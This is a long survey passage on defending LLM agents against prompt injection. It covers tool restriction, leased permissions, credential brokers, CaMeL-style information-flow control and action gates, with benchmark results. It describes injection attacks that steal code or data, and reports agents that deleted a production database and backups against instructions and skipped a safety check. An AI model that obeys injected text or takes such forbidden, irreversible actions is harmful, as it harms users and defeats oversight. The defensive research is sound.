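Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that followed an injected instruction whenever the tool it named was visible, which is the worst case. With every tool visible, 26 risky tools were visible at each step and all the injections succeeded. Showing only the tools that the task needed next cut the number of visible risky tools to an average of 0.20 and the attack success rate to 25%. Adding the authorisation check stopped every injection, and the agent completed every task. But when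 λ was only 0.5, 11% of tasks failed because the search kept choosing a risky shortcut that the check blocked.

Seven commercial and open models, tested in place of the simple program, gave exactly the same figures, 25% without the authorisation check and zero with it. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 25% is the share of the 80 stress tasks that contained a risky shortcut. Where the interface allowed it, the test forced models to pick one of the visible tools, so a model that would otherwise have refused may not have been able to. Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks.

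The protection depends on where the authorisation comes from. When injected text could set the authorisation facts, the attack success rate returned to 25%. In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email also sets "deletion_approved", on the assumption that the value comes from verified metadata or an explicit user action. A developer who copied the contract without adding a check on the value's source would let the agent delete any message it had read.

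Writing a contract for every tool takes time. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, a system for OpenClaw that limits tools by broad type of task instead. OpenClaw gives every session at least 15 tools, although a session that summarises a document may use only one. AgentWarden classifies the user's first message as one of six types of task, such as summarising or web research. It then gives the model a list of the tools it can use and adds the rest to OpenClaw's list of denied tools, which leaves four for a summary. A proxy between OpenClaw and the model checks each tool call, first with fixed rules and then with a small language model. Another component applies reinforcement learning to the logs to find the smallest useful set of tools for each type of task.

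In a run of 500 tasks, 100 of them hostile, the proxy blocked 38 of the hostile tasks and the agent's own model refused 54. The other eight led to no dangerous calls. About 22 of the proxy's 117 total blocks stopped legitimate file writes.

The results were much worse on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 949 cases of injected instructions. The attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool results, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. But an injected instruction to move money still needs a tool call to work, and AgentWarden let most of those calls through, probably because the user's own task needs the same tools. A list of tool names can't distinguish a payment to the user's landlord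 from a payment to a thief. That requires limits on the tool's arguments, such as the recipient.

The learned part also failed outside the simulation it trained in. It allowed only a memory search for every type of task, so AgentWarden fell back on its developers' handwritten lists of what each type of task needs. In a separate comparison on 100 tasks, those lists raised the share of available tools that the agent used from 7.8% to 17.7%, and learning raised it further to 22.7%, so most of the gain came from the lists.

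### Elastic least privilege

AgentWarden sets the available tools at the start of a session and keeps them fixed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* instead proposes permissions that grow during a task and then return to a small starting set. The paper reports no experiment, and the figures in its worked example come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters.

The model has three boundaries. The baseline is the authority that an agent holds at rest, without spending any of its budget. The owner sets the envelope, which is the most authority the agent can obtain without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set the ceiling, which permanently rules out certain operations and combinations, such as deleting a repository or holding all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Neither a large budget nor extra credit from the owner can lift the ceiling.

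An agent holds any permission above the baseline as a temporary lease. An issuer, which is software outside the model, grants each lease as a short-lived credential and revokes it when it expires. Read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access, which allows changing settings or permissions, 9. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can hold read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for just under 7 minutes.

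Each minute of a lease counts as the lease's weight times a multiplier, s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already acquired. If a rule forbids three properties together, a session with one of them has φ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and a multiplier of 3. A third would make the multiplier infinite, but the issuer refuses that request before it does this calculation. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives back the permission that added it, because the model's context still contains what the model read.

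The agent's requests draw on a budget. In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, and the issuer withdraws every lease if the budget reaches zero. Each request also makes later ones use more of the budget. This increase starts at 25% and halves every 30 minutes. If the budget is too low for a request inside the envelope, the request goes to the owner.

In the example of the programmer's failing build, the assistant can always read the issues in her public repository. Strangers can write those issues, so the session starts with one of the three properties. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both permissions. Reading and writing together therefore use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 240 units if the assistant holds both permissions for 20 minutes.

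The assistant can use fewer units by reading first. Reading for six minutes to find the fault uses 6 × 1.5 = 9 units. The assistant then requests write access, and with the surcharge the two leases use about 14 units a minute, or 84 over six minutes. The total is 93 units, and the assistant has held write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

In the paper's simulated attack, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests read access to one private repository a minute, and the first eight leases together use 49.3 units of its budget a minute. The remaining budget can't cover a ninth, so the owner sees a single alert, which grows to cover 22 private repositories though the task was only to summarize issues. The budget runs out about ten minutes later. By then the assistant has had access to eight private repositories for between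 11 and 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy them. The ceiling prevents the theft by blocking the assistant from opening a pull request on a public repository. It blocks another attempt after the leases have ended, because the session has still read private data.

The budget puts a firm limit on exposure. Over any period, the sum of each leased permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any credit from the owner. In the example, this sum is at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 in an hour, and less once the multiplier applies. The paper says this limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds, and recommends that anything irreversible go into the ceiling or require approval for each use.

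These guarantees also assume that every route to a resource passes through the issuer. That assumption failed when Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to another agent platform, DeepAgents, because a local shell component ran commands on the host machine without producing any tool call for the proxy to inspect. The ceiling also depends on correct labels, because an external channel mislabeled as internal would complete the forbidden combination unnoticed.

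These limits can also block legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository will exceed the limit and need an exception from the owner. An injected instruction can use up the budget and leave the agent unable to do its job.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is that the model sees what is charged to its budget, including charges for permissions it isn't using, and can return those permissions early. The experiment with privilege labels gives some reason to doubt that seeing the charges will be enough to change what models choose. In the elastic model, though, a planner that ignores the charges still runs out of budget and is still subject to the ceiling.

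### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent that holds a password or key can reveal it as well as use it. A credential proxy keeps the secret in a separate process and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the secret without holding it. An injected instruction to print the key then fails because the agent never had it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a proxy of this kind, called a broker. The agent opens a session and asks for permission to do something specific, such as sending one type of request to one address on a company's server. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, which works like a capability token for that session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the destination, the size and structure of the message, how many times the handle has been used and whether someone is replaying an old request. It then adds the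 key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.

These restrictions matter because a proxy can be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. If a proxy adds a valid key to whatever the agent sends, an attacker who controls the agent can use the key without seeing it. Jin and colleagues object to general-purpose proxies for this reason, because they would let the agent redirect requests and change their contents. Similarly, if the broker only signed requests for remote logins, the agent could use it to reach other machines. The broker therefore runs an approved command itself and checks the identity of the machine it connects to.

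In tests, prompts that asked for a web service's key obtained it every time from two systems that gave the agent the key directly, and never from CapSeal. None of the systems revealed the keys for remote logins. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. The tests don't show that the broker reduced misuse of keys, because no attempt at unauthorised use succeeded on any of the systems, including the two without a broker.

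### Passing permissions to other agents

When one agent gives part of its work to another, it should pass on fewer permissions than it has. *Authorization Architectures* describes what can happen otherwise. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator forwards the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's request covered only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. The bank can verify the caller but cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the request.

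The finance agent needed payment rights for other work, so restricting each agent to its own job would not have prevented this. An agent that delegates a task also has to pass on the limits for that task. One way is to use macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can add restrictions to. The orchestrator could add "read only", "this inbox" and "expires in ten minutes" to its own token and give the result to the next agent. The service that receives the token must interpret and check those restrictions, and the finance agent must use that token for the task instead of its own broader credential.

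Elastic least privilege makes sub-agents share their parent's budget and inherit the properties of its session. Otherwise an agent could read private data, start a fresh sub-agent and have it post the data publicly. Ji and colleagues compare this to two phone apps that can steal a user's email credentials only by working together, because one can read the credentials and the other can reach the internet.

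SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes and records how information moves between them in a graph. It then applies fixed rules to allow a path through the graph, block it or ask the user. None of the benchmark attacks succeeded against it, including those involving confused deputies and untrusted agents, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that puts each tool in its own compartment, reduced task success by up to 34%. SEAgent assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to, so the results don't cover a model that exceeds its permissions without such input.

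### Who sets the permissions

Several parties share the work of narrowing an agent's permissions. The agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials and decides how users delegate authority to the agent. The organisation that deploys the agent chooses its permissions and reviews them when the agent or its model changes. If the agent can keep running after a user's session ends, the organisation also needs a policy on whether the credentials expire or require new approval. A cloud platform can tie a credential to one running environment so a thief can't use it elsewhere.

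Developers have to leave some of the work of restricting an agent to the people who deploy it, especially when the software is open source. Anthropic advises people who use its computer-control tool to run it in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, but deployers have to set that up. Without isolation, an attacker who takes over the agent can take over the machine it runs on. In its guidance for OpenClaw, Huawei Cloud also warns against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

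## Separating the part that reads untrusted content from the part that acts

Some tasks need a dangerous combination of permissions, even when the designer grants nothing extra. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send messages of its own, so a stranger can try to control what it sends. Hiding its other tools doesn't prevent this, because the attack uses the same tools as the task.

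*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. This rule covers the model's answers as well as its tool calls, because a link in an answer can leak private data, and text in an answer can pass the attack on to another model that reads it later.

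The usual alternatives are to train models to ignore injections or to filter injections out, but neither method is guaranteed to stop every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences after adapting to each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Their designs therefore rule out some tasks to protect the agent during the rest.

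The simplest way to follow the rule is to take tools away from the agent when it reads something untrusted. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site, with the account number at the end of the address. If the software around the model removes the fetching tool when the email arrives, any request the model makes for that page will fail.

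Dongol showed in a computer-checked proof that this method stops an injection from revealing anything the task itself would not reveal. The software must withdraw every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read and never give those tools back. Withdrawing them one step after the read is too late because the model can obey the injection in between. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model doesn't look at the secret when deciding whether to obey.

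Alice's agent doesn't need web pages to write her summary, so it loses nothing, but an agent that had to reply to the email would lose the tool it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that let an agent work with untrusted content and still act.

### Fixing the actions in advance

In the action-selector pattern, a model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list, and the results never return to the model. A customer-service bot could link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. An action can also have blanks for the model to fill, such as the product name in a database query. Hidden instructions in the results can't affect the model because it never reads them. For the same reason, the bot can't answer a question about what the order contains. The pattern suits assistants with a short list of routine jobs.

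Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the request itself. A malicious user may write this text, or an honest user may copy it from a web page. Suppose a customer asks a bot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the request from the model's context, and the model writes its answer from the search results. The request can still influence which search runs, and the pattern does not protect against instructions hidden in the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to chatbots for customer service and medical information.

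Plan-then-execute lets a tool call use the result of an earlier one. A planner lists the calls before the agent reads any data, and the software then works through the list. For example, if a user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the planner writes one call to read today's calendar and another to send an email to John's work address. The planner leaves the body of the email blank, and the software fills it with the calendar data.

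Suppose a stranger sends the user an invitation whose description contains an instruction for the agent to forward her inbox. The plan has no step that reads the inbox, and its only email goes to John, so the instruction fails. But the stranger can still control what John receives. The email could contain a false schedule or a link to a fraudulent login page, and it would come from the user's own account. The fixed plan protects the choice of actions, a property known as control-flow integrity, but not the content of the message. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar case, in which an agent finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can use the summary for phishing.

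The damage depends on which parts of a call the planner leaves blank. If the user had asked the agent to send her schedule to whoever organised her first meeting, the address would come from the calendar too, and the stranger could supply it.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the component that carries out the plan only the tool the current step needs, much as risk-aware causal gating does. The pattern suits tasks with several steps the planner can foresee, but its simplest version can't adapt when a step fails. Some systems let the planner revise the plan then, but if it reads the tool results while doing so, an injection in them can influence the new plan.

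### Reading without acting

The map-reduce pattern keeps untrusted text away from the part that acts by limiting what the part that reads can return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with the same job the invoice assistant does.

Suppose the Finder returns 40 recent files, including a supplier's PDF with hidden text that asks for the payroll file. In the "map" step, the software starts a separate model for each file. Each model sees only that file, has no tools, and must answer yes or no to whether the file contains an invoice. In the "reduce" step, the Sender emails the files that received a yes to accounting.

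The hidden text may gain complete control of the model that reads it, but the software accepts only a yes or a no from that model. A no leaves the PDF where it is, and a yes sends it to accounting, which the supplier could also have achieved by uploading a fake invoice. The hidden text can't affect the answers about the other 39 files because no other model reads it. None of the 40 models can open the payroll file or send anything.

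This is stricter than the Reader's original design, which also returned a date, though a date in a fixed format would still be safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a second model to write and send the email, where the Sender uses ordinary code. That is acceptable as long as nothing the model receives can contain an injection. It therefore can't be given the files' names, because the people who upload the files choose them.

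Map-reduce doesn't guarantee correct answers. It also leaves the hidden text in the PDF, so an agent in the accounting department that opens the attachment is exposed to the same attack. The pattern suits jobs that apply one small judgement to many separate items, such as screening CVs, but is less suitable when the judgement depends on comparing whole documents, because each model reads only one document.

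The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A planner receives the user's instructions and can call tools but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content. The planner can receive the quarantined model's answers in a restricted form, as in map-reduce, or use them without reading them. For example, the planner can have the quarantined model find an email address in a document. The software stores the address in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner then calls the email tool with that variable as the recipient, and the software fills in the real address when it runs the call.

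An instruction in the document therefore never reaches the planner. But the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of the right one, and the planner can't detect the error. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find uses for the pattern in five of their ten case studies, including assistants for email, booking and software engineering.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a program instead of a list of calls. The program can contain branches and loops, call tools, and pass untrusted text to quarantined models. This suits longer tasks. The program for John's schedule always sends one email to John, but it has the same weakness as the plan because the calendar still determines the email's contents.

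### CaMeL and the tracking of information

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate its programs with one that tells a colleague about a meeting. In simplified form it reads:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
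send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, which CaMeL treats as trusted. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner never sees the channel's messages.
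3. When the program needs to understand text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values keeps their labels, so Bob's address carries the label of the messages it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call and the labels on its arguments and then allows or refuses the call.

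The CaMeL paper calls these labels "capabilities". Each one describes where a value came from and who may see it but, unlike a capability token, doesn't by itself give anyone the right to do anything. Security engineers call the general method information-flow control.

Suppose someone posts a false address for Bob in the channel. The program still runs the same three lines, but the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks the message. It would also block the message if the address were correct, because the label records only where the address came from.

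The readers label protects secrets. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that the readers of a calendar event can be the user and the people invited to it, and that its description may count as trusted only if the user wrote it. A policy can then block any email that would send the event's data to anyone else. In the schedule example, such a policy might stop the agent from sending John a list of meetings he wasn't invited to, even though the user asked for it. A false entry in the schedule would still reach him unless a policy also required the body of the email to come from trusted sources, which would block any schedule that included other people's invitations.

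### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which AgentWarden stopped few attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) count 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals across AgentDojo's four suites, one of which simulates the messaging service Slack. Pairing every task with every goal in its suite gives 949 attacked cases. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), AgentDojo marks places where an attacker could plant text, such as an email from an unknown sender, and inserts the attack there. After each run, it compares the final state of the simulated environment with the expected state, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of whether it moved money or sent an email.

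*AutoDojo* (2026) reran three of the suites with both fixed attacks and attacks of its own. The fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash. With CaMeL or DRIFT, another defence that depends on an initial plan, they succeeded between 0 and 6.4% of the time across nine combinations of defence and model. When there was no attack, the same nine combinations completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% for unprotected Gemini.

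Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared it with CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL that checks the program before it runs.

| Suite | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Blocked by both systems | Failed in both systems | Completed only with CaMeLoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
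| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 17 | 22 | 9 |

CaMeL completed about half of the tasks. The 22 failures happened because the planner's program didn't do what the user asked, and a stronger model would probably reduce them. It would help less with the 17 blocked tasks, where the policies refused legitimate work. The false denial rate was therefore at least 17.5% of tasks, and probably higher, because most of the disagreements between the two systems came from CaMeL blocking a task based on information that was available only when the program ran. The policies blocked 12 of the 37 Slack and banking tasks but none of the travel tasks, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular company should expect.

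### A leak that passes every check

Labels on values can miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes. Dongol demonstrates this with a program that asks a quarantined model a question and branches on the answer, sending an outsider the number 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. The planner wrote both numbers into the program, so they carry no private label and either message passes the check.

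Suppose the outsider emails to propose a meeting, and the program gives the quarantined model both the email and the user's private notes to check for a conflict. The outsider has hidden an instruction in the email to answer yes if the notes mention a merger. The program then sends 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The outsider has learned a secret, although no value derived from the notes left the system. If the agent answers every email, the outsider can learn more by sending more emails.

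Dongol defines a leak by comparing each agent with a reference agent that runs the same program under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two secrets that no input to the reference agent would distinguish. The branching program fails this test. The result applies to a small formal model of CaMeL's normal mode, not to CaMeL's actual code. CaMeL's strict mode labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this channel, but Dongol leaves analyzing that mode to future work.

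According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some dependencies, especially on branches that the program doesn't take. For example, a program might set a variable to 0 and change it to 1 only if a secret condition holds. If the condition is false, the second assignment never runs and the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value of 0 reveals that the condition was false.

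Stricter labels also block more legitimate work. Dongol modelled a dual-model agent that had no branch and whose checks refused any message containing a private value. The agent was secure no matter how the quarantined model behaved, but it also refused the legitimate reply. It leaked again if the attacker could see the contents of refused requests, for instance in an error message.

The invoice assistant also branches on a quarantined model's answers, but it gives each quarantined model only one file. A hostile PDF can't make the answer depend on the payroll file because the model that reads the PDF never receives that file. Limiting what each quarantined model receives therefore reduces this kind of leak even where the labels miss it.

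### When protected agents pass work to each other

CaMeL's protection applies to one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, with CaMeL running in each. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

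The database agent retrieved the records without exposing them to its own planner or the orchestrator's, and the orchestrator's program was the same with or without the attack. But that program inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into a request for the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. Its planner therefore treated the planted instruction as part of that request and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the attacker.

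Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. They also prove that in any system of two or more such agents, if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can use results in their requests to each other, some user request will let that data affect what the agents do. The invoice payment described earlier, in which an orchestrator forwarded a stranger's instruction to a finance agent, is the same kind of failure.

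Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a plain instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named variables, which the planner can use without seeing their values. For example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the attached content to the attached recipient, and pass the summary as a variable. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, so policies can still apply to them in the next agent.

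To test the system, they divided the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The table gives attack success rates over the 949 attacked cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
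| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack on the individually protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. The average of 0.2% understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the flaw, because AgentDojo's attacks were designed for single agents.

The figures for unprotected models also need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks in this setting, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. Unprotected GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large public competition found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

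Multi-CaMeL assumes that agents form a tree in which each has a single parent, so it doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory or message each other freely. It also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's interpreter.

### What the separation costs

CaMeL reduces performance most on tasks whose next step depends on something the agent reads. An ordinary agent can choose a new step at that point, but a CaMeL agent, like the fixed workflow that couldn't follow a supplier's link, can take only the steps its planner thought of in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures they examined had this cause. They tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator shares among four sub-agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5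 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Stronger models seem to write programs that cover more possibilities, although the trend wasn't perfectly regular.

Fixed programs can also go wrong without raising an error. When a sub-agent had no data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program used that data as if it were for the right dates. An agent that read the reply before choosing its next step might have noticed the mismatch.

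AgentDojo probably understates how much these defences reduce task completion, because many of its tasks are simple. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 560 attack cases and 60 open-ended tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average. Every task requires the agent to change its plans as it goes and to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Task completion dropped severely with CaMeL, DRIFT and a defence that selects the tools in advance. Such drops are hard to avoid, because a design that stops content from choosing actions blocks useful instructions as well as hostile ones.

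The separation can also make an agent faster or slower. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that a fixed plan can save time and money, because the agent calls its large planning model once and can leave the remaining steps to smaller models or ordinary code. CaMeL, however, adds calls to a quarantined model and has to run an interpreter. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input.

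Finally, people have to prepare the tools and write the policies. CaMeL's planner writes code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers have to describe exactly what each tool returns. This is a modest job, done once per tool. Writing the policies takes more judgement. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's version of AgentDojo has only four small simulated environments, but it needs 28 policies for functions that change something and rules for labelling the output of 46 functions that only read. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies because they would have had to choose among many possible sets. Their results therefore cover attacks that try to change which actions the agent takes, but not the protection that policies would give to the contents of a permitted email.

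### Use in products

Products have begun to adopt some of these ideas. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now included a system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels pass through tool calls automatically, and according to Microsoft's documentation, the software enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. Dongol describes FIDES's central rule as letting a call proceed only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input.

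Microsoft justifies the approach with the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. Labels can work even when the model doesn't recognise the attack, provided developers use the feature and label their data sources correctly.

Finished agents appear to have been slower to adopt these designs. A 2026 sponsored article in SC Media, by a writer at the security company Sophos, reported that no mainstream agent, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. This is compatible with Microsoft's release, since FIDES is part of a toolkit and is a different design from CaMeL, but a sponsored article is weak evidence about a whole market. The article advises companies not to wait for such designs, but to assume that an attacker will take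 control of the model and rely on controls outside it, such as sandboxes, limits on network access and human approval.

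## Checking each action before it runs

As Yue's inbox showed, an agent can do harm without reading any hostile text. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own how to resolve it, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent also deleted all the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

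According to the summary, the cause was the agent's misreading of its task, which a filter for hostile text can't catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent failed a pre-deployment safety check and retried with an option that skipped the check. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's defence is to check the action and block it if it is dangerous.

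### From proposal to effect

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and measured a system that checks actions this way. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all the tests ran on one Windows computer. In this system, an action goes through four steps:

1. The planner, a model, drafts the action but doesn't run it.
2. The policy gate, which is software outside the model, compares the action with a file of 17 rules. It allows the action, denies it or asks a person.
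3. The executor checks that the gate approved this particular action, and then runs it.
4. The sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits access to files, the network and other programs, restricts what the action can do while it runs.

Suppose a programmer's coding assistant proposes to delete an old log file. The gate checks that the file is in the project folder and allows the deletion, and the executor carries it out. If the gate had misread the request and the file was a system file, the sandbox should still stop the deletion. The agent can't approve its own action by editing the gate, the gate's rules or the system's log, because it can't write to them. Other agents shouldn't be able to approve the action either, because that would undo the separation between proposing actions and approving them.

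### Commands and structured requests

The assistant could propose the deletion as a shell command, which is free text. The gate then has to work out what the text will do, which is difficult because people can write the same operation in many ways, and its effect can depend on the current folder and the computer's settings. A typed call, or structured request, leaves much less to interpret:

```
operation: delete_file
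path: /home/ana/shop/build/old.log
```

The operation comes from a fixed list, the full path identifies one file, and every argument has a stated type. The gate can therefore check each field against its rules without parsing a command.

Jing tested one variant that accepted only structured requests. Four of 18 bypass attacks succeeded against it, but the sample is too small and too different from the others to show how much the format helped.

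A well-formed request can still contain a value that the agent wasn't authorized to choose. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a log from an automated test. The agent can legitimately use the log to identify which file failed, but it shouldn't use the log to mark a change as approved or choose a command to run on the production system. Like CaMeL, the paper's system therefore checks where the value of each sensitive field came from. For shell commands, trusted code fills in the arguments, the environment settings and the working folder.

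In a test of 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action, but the agent safely completed only 231 of them. The system couldn't parse the model's output in 73 cases and found no authorisation for the proposed effect in another 61. In the remaining 35, the authorised action ran but didn't accomplish the task.

Structured requests are less informative when an agent runs programs it wrote itself. A request to run `cleanup.py` may name the operation and the full path, but the effect depends on what the script contains. The gate therefore has to examine the script as well as the request, and the sandbox has to limit what the script can do if the gate misses something.

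### Deciding what to allow

The gate refuses any action that no rule allows. This default denial applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Jing's system also treats a question left unanswered for a fixed time as a refusal.

A designer also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an action goes ahead if the code that checks it raises an error. This prevents faulty checks from blocking legitimate work, but it can also let a dangerous action through. For privileged actions, refusing to run the action is safer. Jing tested this in 32 cases by breaking something the system needed, such as the policy file, and reported that the system failed safely in 87.5% of them.

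The simplest gates are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same action and system state. *Reason Less, Verify More* uses short functions that examine the tool's name, its arguments and the current database. If one rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

*NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to turn an organisation's written policy into such rules, once for each version of the policy. Checking an action then requires no model. In one set of 288 attacked cases, the agent attempted the attacker's action in 122, and the gate blocked it every time. When a model checked each action against the policy instead, the agent did about as well at completing tasks, but the checks needed 347 model calls. When a local model did the checking, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

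Deterministic rules can still be wrong, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that they don't prove the policy is complete. They are also hard to write in advance for a general agent, because the right rules depend on the task.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model write a new policy for each task from only the user's request and the tool descriptions. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent her money last week, the policy can require the agent to list her transactions first, then allow a payment only if its recipient and amount match a sender and an amount from last week.

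Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by asking whether a completely hijacked agent could carry out each attack without breaking the rules. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. The agent's success rate stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. But a vague request still produces a broad policy, and the policies don't protect a user who asks the agent to delete the wrong file.

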